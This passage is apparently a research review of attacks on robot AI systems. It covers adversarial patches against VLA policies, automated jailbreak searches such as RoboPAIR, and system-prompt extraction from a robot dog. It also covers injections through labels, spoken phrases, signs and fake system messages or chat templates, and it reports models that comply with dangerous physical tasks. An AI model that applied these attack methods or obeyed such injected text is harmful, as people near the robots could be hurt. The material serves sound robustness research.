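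Pang and colleagues don't explain why UADA did better. One possible reason is that OpenVLA and π0.5 both learnt to move a robot arm, while PaliGemma did not. UADA patches often resemble parts of an arm, and π0 also did much worse with a second arm in the camera image. However, in Lu and colleagues' tests, UADA patches left π0 at 88.5% to 91.5%, hardly below its normal rate. *VLA-Hijack* makes arm-like patches on purpose, which would be a better test of this idea, but its 12 victims include no π model.

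### Retraining, denoising and a second camera

Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's resistance partly to retraining. Physical Intelligence changed a large share of PaliGemma's 3 billion parameters when training π0.5, so a patch fitted to the original features may no longer match. Pang and colleagues didn't measure how much the features had changed or test a policy with less retraining. Training OpenVLA updated all of Prismatic's parameters, yet patches made on Prismatic still had some effect on it, so the number of parameters updated can't be the whole explanation. Retraining also can't explain why patches made on OpenVLA have little effect on π0, since those patches never depended on PaliGemma's features.

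Their other explanation is denoising, which π0 does in ten steps. At each step the policy calculates a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the planned movement should change, and applies a tenth of it:

next plan = current plan + velocity ÷ 10.

Pang and colleagues suggest that these repeated steps smooth out the error caused by a patch, but they didn't test this separately. One reason to doubt it is that the policy calculates every velocity from the same patched image, so the ten steps are not independent estimates whose errors would tend to cancel.

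*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) partially tests this by exposing OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST to 17 kinds of disturbance, such as image noise, changed lighting and reworded instructions. π0-FAST has the same backbone as π0 but outputs action tokens instead of denoising a plan. Under these disturbances, π0's average success was 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA's but only 5.1 points higher than π0-FAST's. Denoising therefore seems to account for a small part of π0's advantage. Much of the gap between π0 and OpenVLA may not come from robustness, since OpenVLA's published average on LIBERO is about 20 points lower than π0's without any disturbance.

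These results helped give π0 its reputation for robustness, but few of the disturbances were adversarial and none was an optimised patch. Some ordinary faults also cut π0's success rate sharply, from 96.0% to 51.4% with Gaussian noise in the image and to 20.8% with dead pixels.

Xu and colleagues propose a third explanation, that a second camera gives the policy information the patch hasn't corrupted. Their encoder-based patches had a net effect of 26.5 points on π0 and 50.5 on OpenVLA-OFT, which also has two cameras. They suggest that π0 resisted the patches better because its robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT inherited an encoder trained mainly on outside views. They note that the models differ in other ways, and their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cameras.

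*RefCloth* (2026) does isolate it, by running π0.5 on the Object suite and replacing a plain tablecloth with an adversarially patterned one in the main view, the wrist view or both. Across 100 attempts per condition, success fell by 10 points with only the main view affected, 23 with only the wrist view, and 64 with both. One clean view therefore protected the policy considerably, and the drop with both views affected was much larger than the two single-view drops combined.

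This could help explain the results of Lu and colleagues if their patch appeared only in the main view. It can't explain why the PaliGemma patches failed, because Pang and colleagues put a patch in each view. The cloth also changed about 12% of the pixels in the main view and 35% in the wrist view, while the patches covered 5%. A policy that withstands small patches may still fail when an adversarial pattern covers much more of the scene.

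### A patch made for the π models

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, tested what happens when the attacker has the victim's weights. They pasted a small patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image and left the main camera's image clean. They optimised the patch to change the policy's velocity at the first denoising step as much as possible. The table shows the share of normally solvable tasks that each patch broke, calculated as

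share broken = (success without a patch − success with it) ÷ success without a patch.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Encoder attack by Xu and colleagues | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Each figure is an average over the four LIBERO suites and three patches. The patches covered about 2% of the wrist image on π0 and 8% on π0.5, except that the encoder attack needed the 8% size on both. Without a patch, π0 completed 95.0% of tasks and π0.5 completed 97.3%, so DRIFT reduced both to a success rate below 1%.

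The robot usually failed by grasping too early. In five recorded attempts, π0's gripper closed within the first seven control steps, whereas without the patch it closed at about step 46. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

DRIFT works because the policy builds its plan in denoising steps, each based on the one before. To trace the error, Tae and Lee showed π0 the patch at one step and clean images at all the others. An error introduced early shrank at first but then grew about threefold, even though the policy was seeing clean images again. This is close to the opposite of the smoothing that Pang and colleagues proposed.

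Patches aimed at several steps were weaker. Those targeting the first three steps broke 77.5% of solvable tasks on π0, and those targeting the first five broke 79.7%. The pixel changes that most disturb early steps partly conflict with those that disturb later ones, so optimising for all of them at once produces a compromise. When Tae and Lee corrected for this conflict, patches aimed at three or five steps broke 100%. UADA, which they adapted to optimise the final movement through all ten steps, may have done badly for a similar reason. If so, its poor result reflects a weak search for a patch rather than a strong policy.

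The three UADA patches also differed greatly in their effect on π0.5. On the Object suite, they broke 33% of solvable tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so one patch must have broken most of the tasks while the other two did little. If the UADA patches that Pang and colleagues made on OpenVLA varied as much, one or two strong patches could be responsible for the surprising damage to π0.5, but their paper doesn't report the variation.

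In DRIFT, π0 and π0.5 failed almost every task even though the main camera's image stayed clean. A clean view from one camera therefore does not protect against a strong enough patch in the other camera's view, so the second camera can explain at most part of why patches made elsewhere barely affect these models.

The encoder attack also casts doubt on the retraining explanation. Tae and Lee ran it on the PaliGemma part of the policy, apparently using π0.5's own weights, and its patches caused fewer task failures than a random patch. If disturbing π0.5's current visual features doesn't make the robot fail, patches made on the original PaliGemma might not have worked even without retraining. But Tae and Lee optimised their patches for much less time than Xu and colleagues did, and attacked only the wrist view, so optimising for longer and attacking both cameras might have worked.

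A failed transfer shows only that a patch made on another model missed whatever the victim model depends on. A robust policy must also withstand patches made for it. By that standard, π0 and π0.5 are not robust in simulation, even though they withstood nearly all the patches that Lu et al. and Pang et al. transferred from other models.

### Whether DRIFT patches transfer

DRIFT patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, although the two models share a maker and an ancestor. A small patch made on π0 broke 0.4% of the tasks π0.5 could normally solve, and a larger one broke 8.9%. A random patch of the larger size broke 6.5%, so little of the larger patch's effect was transfer. A patch made on π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's solvable tasks, including 41.4% on the Long suite. Some of this effect was probably transfer, but Tae and Lee didn't test a random patch of that size on π0.

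They conclude that the two models share the weakness but that each needs its own patch. When they limited how far the patch's pixels could move from their starting colour, the patch broke at most 8.2% of solvable tasks. Doubling the limit raised this to 97%. If a transferred patch loses some of its force in a similar way, it could fall just short of the strength needed to break most tasks and appear to have no effect.

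DRIFT isn't always so specific to one model. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) used it as a comparison when transferring patches from the FastWAM policy to four others. On LIBERO's Object suite, one of the four, Cosmos Policy, completed every task without a patch but only 21% with the DRIFT patch. The paper's own patches reduced this to 7% or 8%. The researchers had made all these patches for the Long suite, so both the tasks and the policy were new.

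For a company that fine-tunes a published π model, it matters more whether a patch made on the published weights would work on its version. Tae and Lee didn't test this. They made their patches from images of the Spatial suite and used them on all four suites, but the published π0 and π0.5 policies for LIBERO each use one set of weights for all four, unlike OpenVLA, which has separate copies. The DRIFT patches therefore worked on new tasks, but always on the model they were made for.

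The evidence from OpenVLA is mixed. UADA patches transferred well between its fine-tuned copies, even though they targeted the action tokens, so a DRIFT patch might still work after similar fine-tuning of π0.5. But DRIFT depends on the velocity that the action head calculates, and Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed OpenVLA-OFT's action head far more than its vision encoder. Researchers could test this by making a DRIFT patch on the published π0.5 and trying it on copies fine-tuned with different robots' data, alongside a random patch of the same size.

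## Jailbreaks of robots that plan with a language model

A jailbreak gets a robot to carry out a request it should refuse, without disrupting its movements as an adversarial patch does. Most research on robot jailbreaks concerns language-model planners. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, October 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, an automated search for jailbreak wordings that succeeded on three systems. It is the founding study of automated robot jailbreaks, but the language models in it are now several generations old.

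### How RoboPAIR searches for a wording

RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a third model, the judge, scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The first model then uses the answer and the score to write a new prompt. The search needs only the target's answers, not its weights.

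PAIR does badly on robots for two reasons. Its prompts often ask for information, such as a tutorial, so a planner that complies produces text and the robot stays still. When the planner writes code, the code may call functions the robot doesn't have or fail to account for an obstacle.

RoboPAIR gives the prompt-writing model a list of the robot's functions and examples of harmful actions, and instructs the judge to look for code. It also adds a fourth model, a checker, which scores from 1 to 10 whether the robot could execute the answer. The search ends early only if the judge's and checker's scores are both high enough. The resulting prompts are ordinary sentences, so a person can read them aloud to a robot that takes only voice commands.

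Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, found a similar problem with chatbot jailbreaks shared online. They tried 100 of these, in five styles, on a robot planner based on GPT-4 Turbo. Harmful requests produced harmful actions 25% of the time on their own, but only 1% to 14% of the time with a jailbreak added, depending on its style. The model often took on the role the jailbreak gave it and stopped acting as a robot controller.

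### Three systems, three searches

Robey and colleagues chose three systems that differ in how much an attacker can know about them. Dolphins is an Nvidia driving model with public weights that takes a short video and a written request and returns a driving plan. The Jackal is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, which the researchers controlled with a GPT-4o planner that couldn't bypass the ordinary control software. They knew the planner's instructions and functions. Unitree's Go2 is a commercial robot dog whose voice assistant sends commands to an OpenAI model.

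For each system, they picked seven harmful actions, such as driving through a busy crossing or blocking an emergency exit, and made five attempts at each. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts on each system succeeded.

| System | Planning model | Access | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Dolphins | Fine-tuned OpenFlamingo | White-box | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal | GPT-4o | Grey-box | 1 | 5 | 35 |
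| Unitree Go2 | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | Black-box | 3 | 17 | 35 |

The criterion for success differed between systems. An attack on Dolphins succeeded if the model wrote a dangerous plan, and no car moved. An attack on the Jackal had to make the robot execute steps towards the harmful goal, and an attack on the Go2 had to make it physically perform the action. RoboPAIR's perfect score covers only seven actions, so it might still fail on others.

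The access labels describe what an attacker could find out, but RoboPAIR did not use the weights even on Dolphins, where they were available. It ran a new search on Dolphins and on the Jackal, so its perfect scores on both are evidence that the method can be reused. They are not evidence that a prompt found for one would work on the other.

### From OpenAI's models to the robot dog

The Go2 result tests transfer because Robey and colleagues ran the search offline rather than on the robot. They first got the Go2 to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that its maker adds to every user's request, which also listed the functions that the planner could call. They then gave the same system prompt to OpenAI's models and ran RoboPAIR on them. Finally, they read the resulting jailbreak prompts aloud to the robot through its phone app.

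The researchers couldn't confirm which model the Go2 used. When asked, the robot consistently answered GPT-3.5, which fitted the release date of its voice assistant. In case this was wrong, the researchers developed one set of jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 and another on GPT-4. Both sets succeeded in all 35 attempts, so at least one set worked on a model other than the one it was developed on.

Both scores were perfect, so we can't tell from them whether the closer surrogate was better. PAIR's wordings succeeded 17 times when GPT-3.5 was the surrogate and 13 times when it was GPT-4. But the whole gap came from one action, entering a forbidden zone, where the GPT-3.5 wordings succeeded five times and the GPT-4 wordings never did. On the other six actions, the GPT-4 wordings succeeded 13 times and the GPT-3.5 wordings 12 times. These results give little evidence that an attacker has to match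 the exact model version.

However, the surrogates came from the same developer as the victim and had the robot's own system prompt and list of functions. The researchers needed access to a Go2 to obtain that prompt, but an attacker could get it from their own Go2 and then use the jailbreak wordings on someone else's. The result is good evidence for transfer between robots of the same make, but much weaker evidence for transfer to a robot with other instructions or another developer's model.

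### Simple rewordings did nearly as well

Robey and colleagues also tried two approaches that involve no search. In one, after the robot refused a harmful request, they asked again for the movements alone, without most of the details that made them harmful. In the other, they put the request into a template written by hand. The table totals the results for all three systems.

| Approach | Successes in 105 attempts |
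|---|---|
| Direct request | 9 |
| Hand-written template | 94 |
| Second request with fewer details | 101 |
| RoboPAIR | 105 |

Much like a random patch in tests on images, the template shows how much an attacker gains without optimising anything. On the Go2, the template succeeded 31 times and the transferred RoboPAIR wordings 35 times, so an attacker could get nearly all the improvement over a direct request without a surrogate. The search mattered most for one task on the Jackal, hiding and watching people in a room, where the template never worked, the second request worked twice in five attempts, and RoboPAIR worked every time.

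These results led Robey and colleagues to ask whether automated jailbreaks are necessary. They call such robots "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". They say this is because the harm a robot does depends on the situation. Walking forward is harmless in an empty room but dangerous with a person in the way, so a model can't recognise the harm from the words alone. Hakki Sevil, a robotics researcher who wasn't involved in the study, similarly says in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that even advanced models lack real understanding of context or consequences.

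Direct requests rarely succeeded, which shows that the models did refuse when the harm was explicit. But whether GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a driving model built on OpenFlamingo refused seems to have depended on how the request was worded. Perhaps none of the three had learnt to refuse physical harm reliably, which is a simpler explanation than a specific flaw they all share. If so, similar wordings would succeed on many robots even if their models were unrelated.

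### BadRobot and POEX across models

*BadRobot*, from July 2024, provides a broader comparison of models. Its attacks assume that the attacker knows nothing about the robot's planner and can only speak to it, like any other user. Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests and altered them in three ways:

- A contextual jailbreak adds a role for the robot to play.
- Safety misalignment exploits a mismatch between words and actions, in which the planner refuses in its spoken reply but still issues the movement commands.
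- Conceptual deception describes the same harmful outcome as a series of innocent-sounding steps. GPT wrote these versions.

The table shows how often each model issued harmful actions. The researchers did not tune the attacks to each model, so the results are closer to a test of transfer than RoboPAIR's separate searches are.

| Model | Plain request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
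|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |

Every attack worked better than a plain request on every model, by 12 to 58 percentage points. The models come from different developers, so the attacks don't depend on a shared base model. But the size of the effect was hard to predict. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o complied with plain requests about equally often, but the contextual jailbreak worked almost twice as often on GPT-4 Turbo. On real robot arms with GPT-4 Turbo as the planner, the attacks succeeded in 68.57% of trials on average, and plain requests in 22.85%.

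In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the transfer of suffixes, short strings of words that, added to the end of a harmful request, make the planner write a plan the robot can execute. They used the gradients of small open models to find a separate suffix for each request, and limited the suffixes to English words so that speech recognition could pick them up.

In a first test, 20 models received 150 plain harmful requests, along with the default system prompts from existing robot software. The models accepted 88% of the requests on average, and only two Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer than 85%. Acceptance depended heavily on the system prompt. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 97% with the default prompt, which describes the model as a writer of robot code, but 11% with a prompt that only told it to turn instructions into actions. With added safety rules, it accepted 9%. Two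 robots with the same planner but different system prompts can therefore differ greatly in what they refuse, even without a jailbreak.

The researchers kept the safety rules in place for the transfer test. They prepared suffixes on three open models and used them unchanged on three commercial ones. The table shows how often the commercial model wrote a harmful plan that a robot could execute.

| Surrogate | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
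|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 12.7% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 29.1% | 27.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.7% | 38.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7% | 46.0% | 24.0% |

All nine combinations paired models from different developers. The suffixes from Llama kept almost all of their effect, raising success by 21 points on Llama itself and by 19 to 23 points on the commercial models. Those from Ministral lost about half of theirs. Lu, Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect similarities in design and training data, but they didn't test this. They also report higher rates, up to 52.7% on GPT-4 Turbo, when they count a request as successful if any of its three suffixes works. That measure overstates how well a single suffix transfers.

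The comparison doesn't include a suffix of random words as a control. An unusual ending might by itself make a model less likely to refuse, just as a random patch can make a robot fail, so some of the increase may not come from the optimisation.

The suffixes also worked on two robots with the same planner. Lu, Huang and colleagues spoke six harmful requests with the suffixes added, ten times each, to a Franka arm and a Unitree G1 humanoid, both running on GPT-4 Turbo. The arm carried out the action in 55% of trials and the humanoid in 72%. Most failures were mechanical, such as a gripper missing the object, so the planner's vulnerability transferred between the robots better than these rates suggest. However, they report no trials on these two robots of requests without the suffixes.

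### Retests on newer models

By 2026 the default behaviour of models had changed, and they refused most plain harmful requests. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a scene and a plain harmful request, and asked only whether the robot should go ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of the requests, two small GPT-5.4 models about 96%, and Gemini 3 Flash 94%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, refused the fewest, 88%.

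Yeke and colleagues then reran the 2024 attacks on the Google model with 590 requests from six datasets. The success rates, averaged over all requests, were as follows.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 12% |
| Safety misalignment | 9% |
| Contextual jailbreak | 22% |
| RoboPAIR | 56% |
| Conceptual deception | 75% |

The two attacks that add text to an otherwise unchanged request had lost most of their effectiveness, and safety misalignment succeeded no more often than a plain request. The attacks that reword the request still worked, which fits the idea that models judge physical harm largely by how someone describes it. With the same model, RoboPAIR's success rate varied from 17% on one dataset to 81% on another. Researchers who compared two models using different requests could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in robustness.

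No robot moved in these tests, and a model that agrees to a reworded request may not then cause the harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the harm actually happened in simulated homes. Its main planner was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that researchers still use for such tests. Conceptual deception caused the intended harm in 32% of attempts, the lowest rate of the five attacks tested, while the contextual jailbreak did so in 55%. The planner was older than the one in *RoboJailBench*, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable, but conceptual deception may look stronger when researchers count only agreement.

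In the same simulation, RoboPAIR caused harm in 50% of attempts when its search was run afresh on the planner. The POEX suffixes caused harm in 53%, and this was true transfer because the researchers had prepared them on Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o completed only 65% of harmless tasks in the simulator, so a success rate of about half may be close to the most the planner could achieve. The results table has no row for harmful requests without a jailbreak, so readers can't tell from it how much the jailbreaks added. Trends were similar with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer open model.

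Refusal also depends on whether the model is answering a question or controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five dangerous tasks without any jailbreak, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup. The models refused 73% of the requests when asked for written instructions, 25% when asked to write code for a simulated robot, and 19% when asked to direct its grippers from camera images.

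Six of the models directed the grippers of a real two-armed robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text but refused none on the robot. In simulation, the refusal rate stayed at 18% when the researchers also told the models what the objects were, so failure to recognize the objects wasn't the main cause of the low refusal rate.

These rates can't be compared directly with those in *RoboJailBench*, because most of the five tasks sound harmless and are dangerous only because of the objects involved. Each task also had only one wording. But asking a model whether to go ahead is closer to a written exchange than to controlling a robot, so the high refusal rates that Yeke and colleagues found may not hold when the same models control robots.

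The transcripts from the real robot support Robey and colleagues' explanation from two years earlier. Claude Fable read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour them in 18 of those 21. In 174 trials where a model went along with the burner task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the models named these hazards when asked in text. The weakness appeared in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which again suggests a common gap in safety training more than a flaw passed from one model to related ones.

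Models still differ in how often they propose dangerous actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, describes ROSClaw, a system that checks each action before a robot executes it. Some models proposed actions outside ROSClaw's safety limits up to 4.8 times as often as others.

None of the three retests tests a jailbreak on a robot controlled by a frontier model from late 2026. Such a test would need requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, and only one task in the trials by Sun and colleagues came close to meeting that condition. The models refused 70 of 118 requests to stab a baby doll, but almost never refused to heat the can, put a power bank in water or push a screwdriver into a toaster.

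## Whether the same words work on other models

Prompt injections are often ordinary words on a label or sign, or spoken near the robot, so researchers can test the same words on several planners. Attackers can target robots that run a VLA in other ways, by adding optimised text to the instruction or making small edits to it.

### The same labels on five language models

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested three injections on five language models. Each model controlled a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, through ROS 2, open-source software that connects a robot's sensors, planner and motors. The robot passed the text on an object's label to the model, then drove to zone A or zone B depending on the model's answer. Every label mentioned zone A first, and an injection succeeded if the robot drove to zone B.

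The direct override was a command to ignore the model's earlier instructions. The fake system message began on a new line and was written to look like a message from the robot's software. The fake template copied the markers that some chat models use to set instructions apart. The table shows how often each succeeded in 100 runs.

| Model | Direct override | Fake system message | Fake template |
|---|---|---|---|
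| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two Llamas had different weaknesses, even though they belong to the same family. Llama 3 8B had the same results as Alibaba's Qwen, and Llama 3.3 70B had the same results as Google's Gemma. Dorzhiev suspects that the way developers train models to follow instructions matters more than size, but didn't test this.

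The comparison is weaker evidence about robots that share a base model. The two Llamas come from the same developer, but they differ in size, so neither can be a fine-tuned copy of the other. The difference in their results also comes from a single wording, the direct override. Dorzhiev set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so 100 runs mostly repeat one answer to one text. The runs measure precisely how often these three injections succeed, but they don't show how the models would respond to others.

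DeepSeek's answers varied from run to run. With the fake template, the injection succeeded in 61 of the 85 runs that produced an answer in time. The other 15 runs counted as failures.

The results may also reflect models following instructions as usual more than any trick in the wording. The label was the robot's only source of tasks, so a model that drove to zone B may have just followed the last instruction on it. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B drove there in 28 of 30 runs after reading a disguised request that didn't mention ignoring earlier instructions.

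### Spoken warnings and an edited copy of one model

Steinberg and Gal came closer to testing a shared base in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (2026). They gave four models 15 short phrases in English and Chinese, presented as transcripts of speech near a simulated home robot. The phrases were orders to stop or warnings of a hazard, such as an overheating motor. An attack counted as successful if the robot stopped.

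Steinberg and Gal compared one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, with a public copy whose weights someone had edited to remove its safety training. Averaged over all phrases and system prompts, the phrases stopped the original in 13.8% of trials and the copy in 14.5%. The weakness therefore survived the edit, although individual phrases could have worked differently on the two models. The copy was also much less reliable when no phrase was injected. Depending on the system prompt, it stopped, called for a human or merely acknowledged what it had heard in 65% to 95% of those trials.

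The phrases also worked on models with no common base. One English order to stop succeeded in more than 33% of trials on every model. The models don't need to share an inherited flaw for this to happen, because a robot should stop when someone nearby shouts a warning.

The most effective language depended on the developer's country. With a system prompt that treated speech as trustworthy, one Chinese phrase stopped Qwen in up to 100% of trials and InternVL3.5, another Chinese model, in 81.3%. An English phrase reached 100% on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 89.6% on OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Steinberg and Gal attribute this to the main language of each model's training data. An attacker might therefore gain more from knowing a planner's country of origin than from knowing its exact version.

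### Signs in the robot's view

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used written signs to mislead models that guide drones and cars. A language model proposes short commands, using the target model's responses as feedback. An optimiser then chooses a command and the sign's colours. The researchers ran this search separately for GPT-4o and for InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model.

A sign counts as transferable here if it works in images that weren't used to design it. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer for such images.

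| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The signs raised the attack's success rate by 71 to 91 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 18 to 52 on InternVL. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was the easier target because it reads text better. In a test with printed signs, a small robotic car faced another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o told the car to drive on in 4% of camera images without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside it. One of GPT-4o's answers mentioned a possible collision but still told the car to proceed because of the sign.

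These results show that the method works on two models, but not that a sign designed for one works on the other. The wording seems more likely to transfer than the colours. In the police-car task, badly chosen words in optimised colours never fooled GPT-4o. Words from the search succeeded 86.5% of the time in plain colours and 92% in optimised ones. Colour mattered much more in the landing task, where optimising it raised success from 25.5% to 72.8%. If those colours suit only GPT-4o, the same sign could lose much of its effect on another model. Testing each model on the signs designed for the other would settle the question.

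Landing signs optimised for single images were also harder to reuse. They succeeded 84% of the time on those images but 48% on new ones. Signs optimised for several images at once succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones. Designing a sign on several models at once might similarly help it work on an unfamiliar model.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated prompt injections on Unitree's Go2, the robot dog that RoboPAIR's wordings had jailbroken two years earlier. This time the planners were Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team used only the robot's camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby made the robot behave more aggressively, and it also responded to a QR code ordering it to run up to a person and jump. Antipov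 gives no success rates and doesn't specify whether the same words worked on both versions of the model. The demonstration shows that the Go2 was still vulnerable to this kind of attack with a different developer's planner, but it doesn't show that any particular wording transferred.

Legible text may affect some VLAs too. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a 2026 demonstration by the security company VicOne, in which a VLA controlled a robot dog. The dog normally made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher held a flyer in front of the picture, printed with bold words about fighting, the dog punched instead. VicOne had trained the VLA itself, so the demonstration can't show how other VLAs would respond.

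### Text optimised to control a VLA

VLAs such as OpenVLA don't learn to refuse in words. The closest they could come to refusing is to keep the arm still, and their training demonstrations don't teach them to do that when a request is harmful. An attacker can therefore try to control the arm's movement directly.

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, adapted chatbot jailbreak methods to attack vision-language-action models (VLAs). They added optimised text to the instruction once, at the start of an attempt, and could make commonly used VLAs produce any movement command they chose. The effect often lasted as the robot moved and new camera images arrived. The text didn't have to describe anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests could miss it.

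Text that controls one model in this way might not control a fine-tuned copy, since targeted patches lost much of their effect even between closely related models. The ranges of OpenVLA's action tokens also depend on the training data, so even if a copy fine-tuned on other recordings produced the intended token, it might move the arm a different distance.

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail may do better, as UADA patches did on OpenVLA's sibling copies. A test of transfer between fine-tunes should therefore count how often the copy makes the attacker's chosen movement separately from how often it fails its task. As a control, it should also include random text of the same length as the attack text.

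### Small edits by a trained attacker

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model to sabotage robots by editing their instructions. The attacker could introduce typing errors, change words or insert clauses, up to 200 characters. It trained against the robot policy π0.5 in the LIBERO simulator and earned a reward when the robot failed a task it had completed with the original instruction. Larger edits reduced the reward. The attacker didn't need the policy's weights.

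Wu and colleagues then tested it on π0.5 and five other VLAs, using tasks they had kept out of its training. The table shows each model's average task success over 60 attempts.

| Victim | Original instruction | Edited instruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 16.7 points |
| π0 | 91.7% | 65.0% | 26.7 points |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.3% | 83.3% | 15.0 points |
| X-VLA | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0 points |
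| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 points |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0% | 70.0% | 25.0 points |

The attacker did at least as well on the five models it had not practised on as on the one it had, with an average loss of 21.3 points across the five. Each attempt counts for 1.7 points, so most of the gaps between models are only a few attempts. The losses on π0 and π0.5 are still notable because patches made on other models barely affected either.

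*SABER* is evidence that a trained attacker can be reused on other models, even though it learnt from only one robot policy. The attacker writes edits for each task, and Wu and colleagues don't report replaying one set of edited sentences on all six models.

The attacker may not have learnt much about π0.5 in particular. When Wu and colleagues gave the same editing tools to GPT-5 mini, without training it for the task, it lowered π0.5's success by 14.5 points, about 2 points less than the trained attacker. Training mainly made the edits less conspicuous. Across the three kinds of attack the researchers tried, the trained attacker changed less than half as many characters as GPT-5 mini.

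Average success fell from 100% to 51.1% on LIBERO's Goal suite, but by only 8.9 points on Spatial, 8.9 on Object and 15.5 on Long. Goal tasks differ mainly in what the robot should do, so the policy depends on the instruction to choose among them. In the other suites, it can probably often recognise a familiar task from the image alone. All six models had their largest loss on Goal, which suggests that the damage depends both on the model and on how much the task relies on language.

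In some of these failures, the robot may have correctly followed the altered instruction and so failed the original task. The limit restricts the size of an edit but not its effect on meaning. Edits meant to cause failure changed 13 characters on average, which is enough to replace the name of one object with another. Wu and colleagues do not report a comparison with random edits of the same size, or how many edits changed what the instruction asked for.

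They also trained one attacker to make the robot take longer and another to make it break safety limits, for example by colliding with things or using too much force. On average, the first lengthened the sequence of movements by 55% and the second increased violations by 33%. Both effects appeared on all six models, but these attackers made much larger edits, averaging 122 characters for the first and 64 for the second.

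### Why legible text needs no shared base

Attacks that use legible text rely on abilities that developers want every model to have, such as reading a sign and following an instruction. Two models can therefore respond to the same words even if they share no weights or training data. Better reading ability might even increase the risk, as Burbano and colleagues suspect it did for GPT-4o.

An optimised string exploits how one model's weights respond to a particular sequence of tokens, so it should work best on closely related models. Steinberg and Gal describe such text as generalising poorly across vendors and model versions, but they tested only ordinary phrases. The *POEX* suffixes did work on other developers' models, but they consisted of English words, so some of the effect may have come from what the words meant.

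Burbano and colleagues also compared signs with an optimised patch. They made the patch using the weights of another model, LLaVA-1.6, and tried to send a drone to the wrong roof. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. The signs, which were made without access to the models' weights, succeeded more often on GPT-4o and InternVL. But the researchers didn't test signs on LLaVA, so part of the difference could come from the models rather than the type of attack.

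### What depends on the robot

Speech recognition can change an injection before it reaches the planner. When Dorzhiev converted the fake template to speech and back, the speech recogniser Whisper turned its markers into ordinary words and got 92% of the text wrong by a standard measure. DeepSeek still sent the robot to zone B in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 61 of 100 for the written version. The request had survived, and the attack evidently didn't need the markers. An optimised string that depends on exact characters would be much less likely to survive the conversion.

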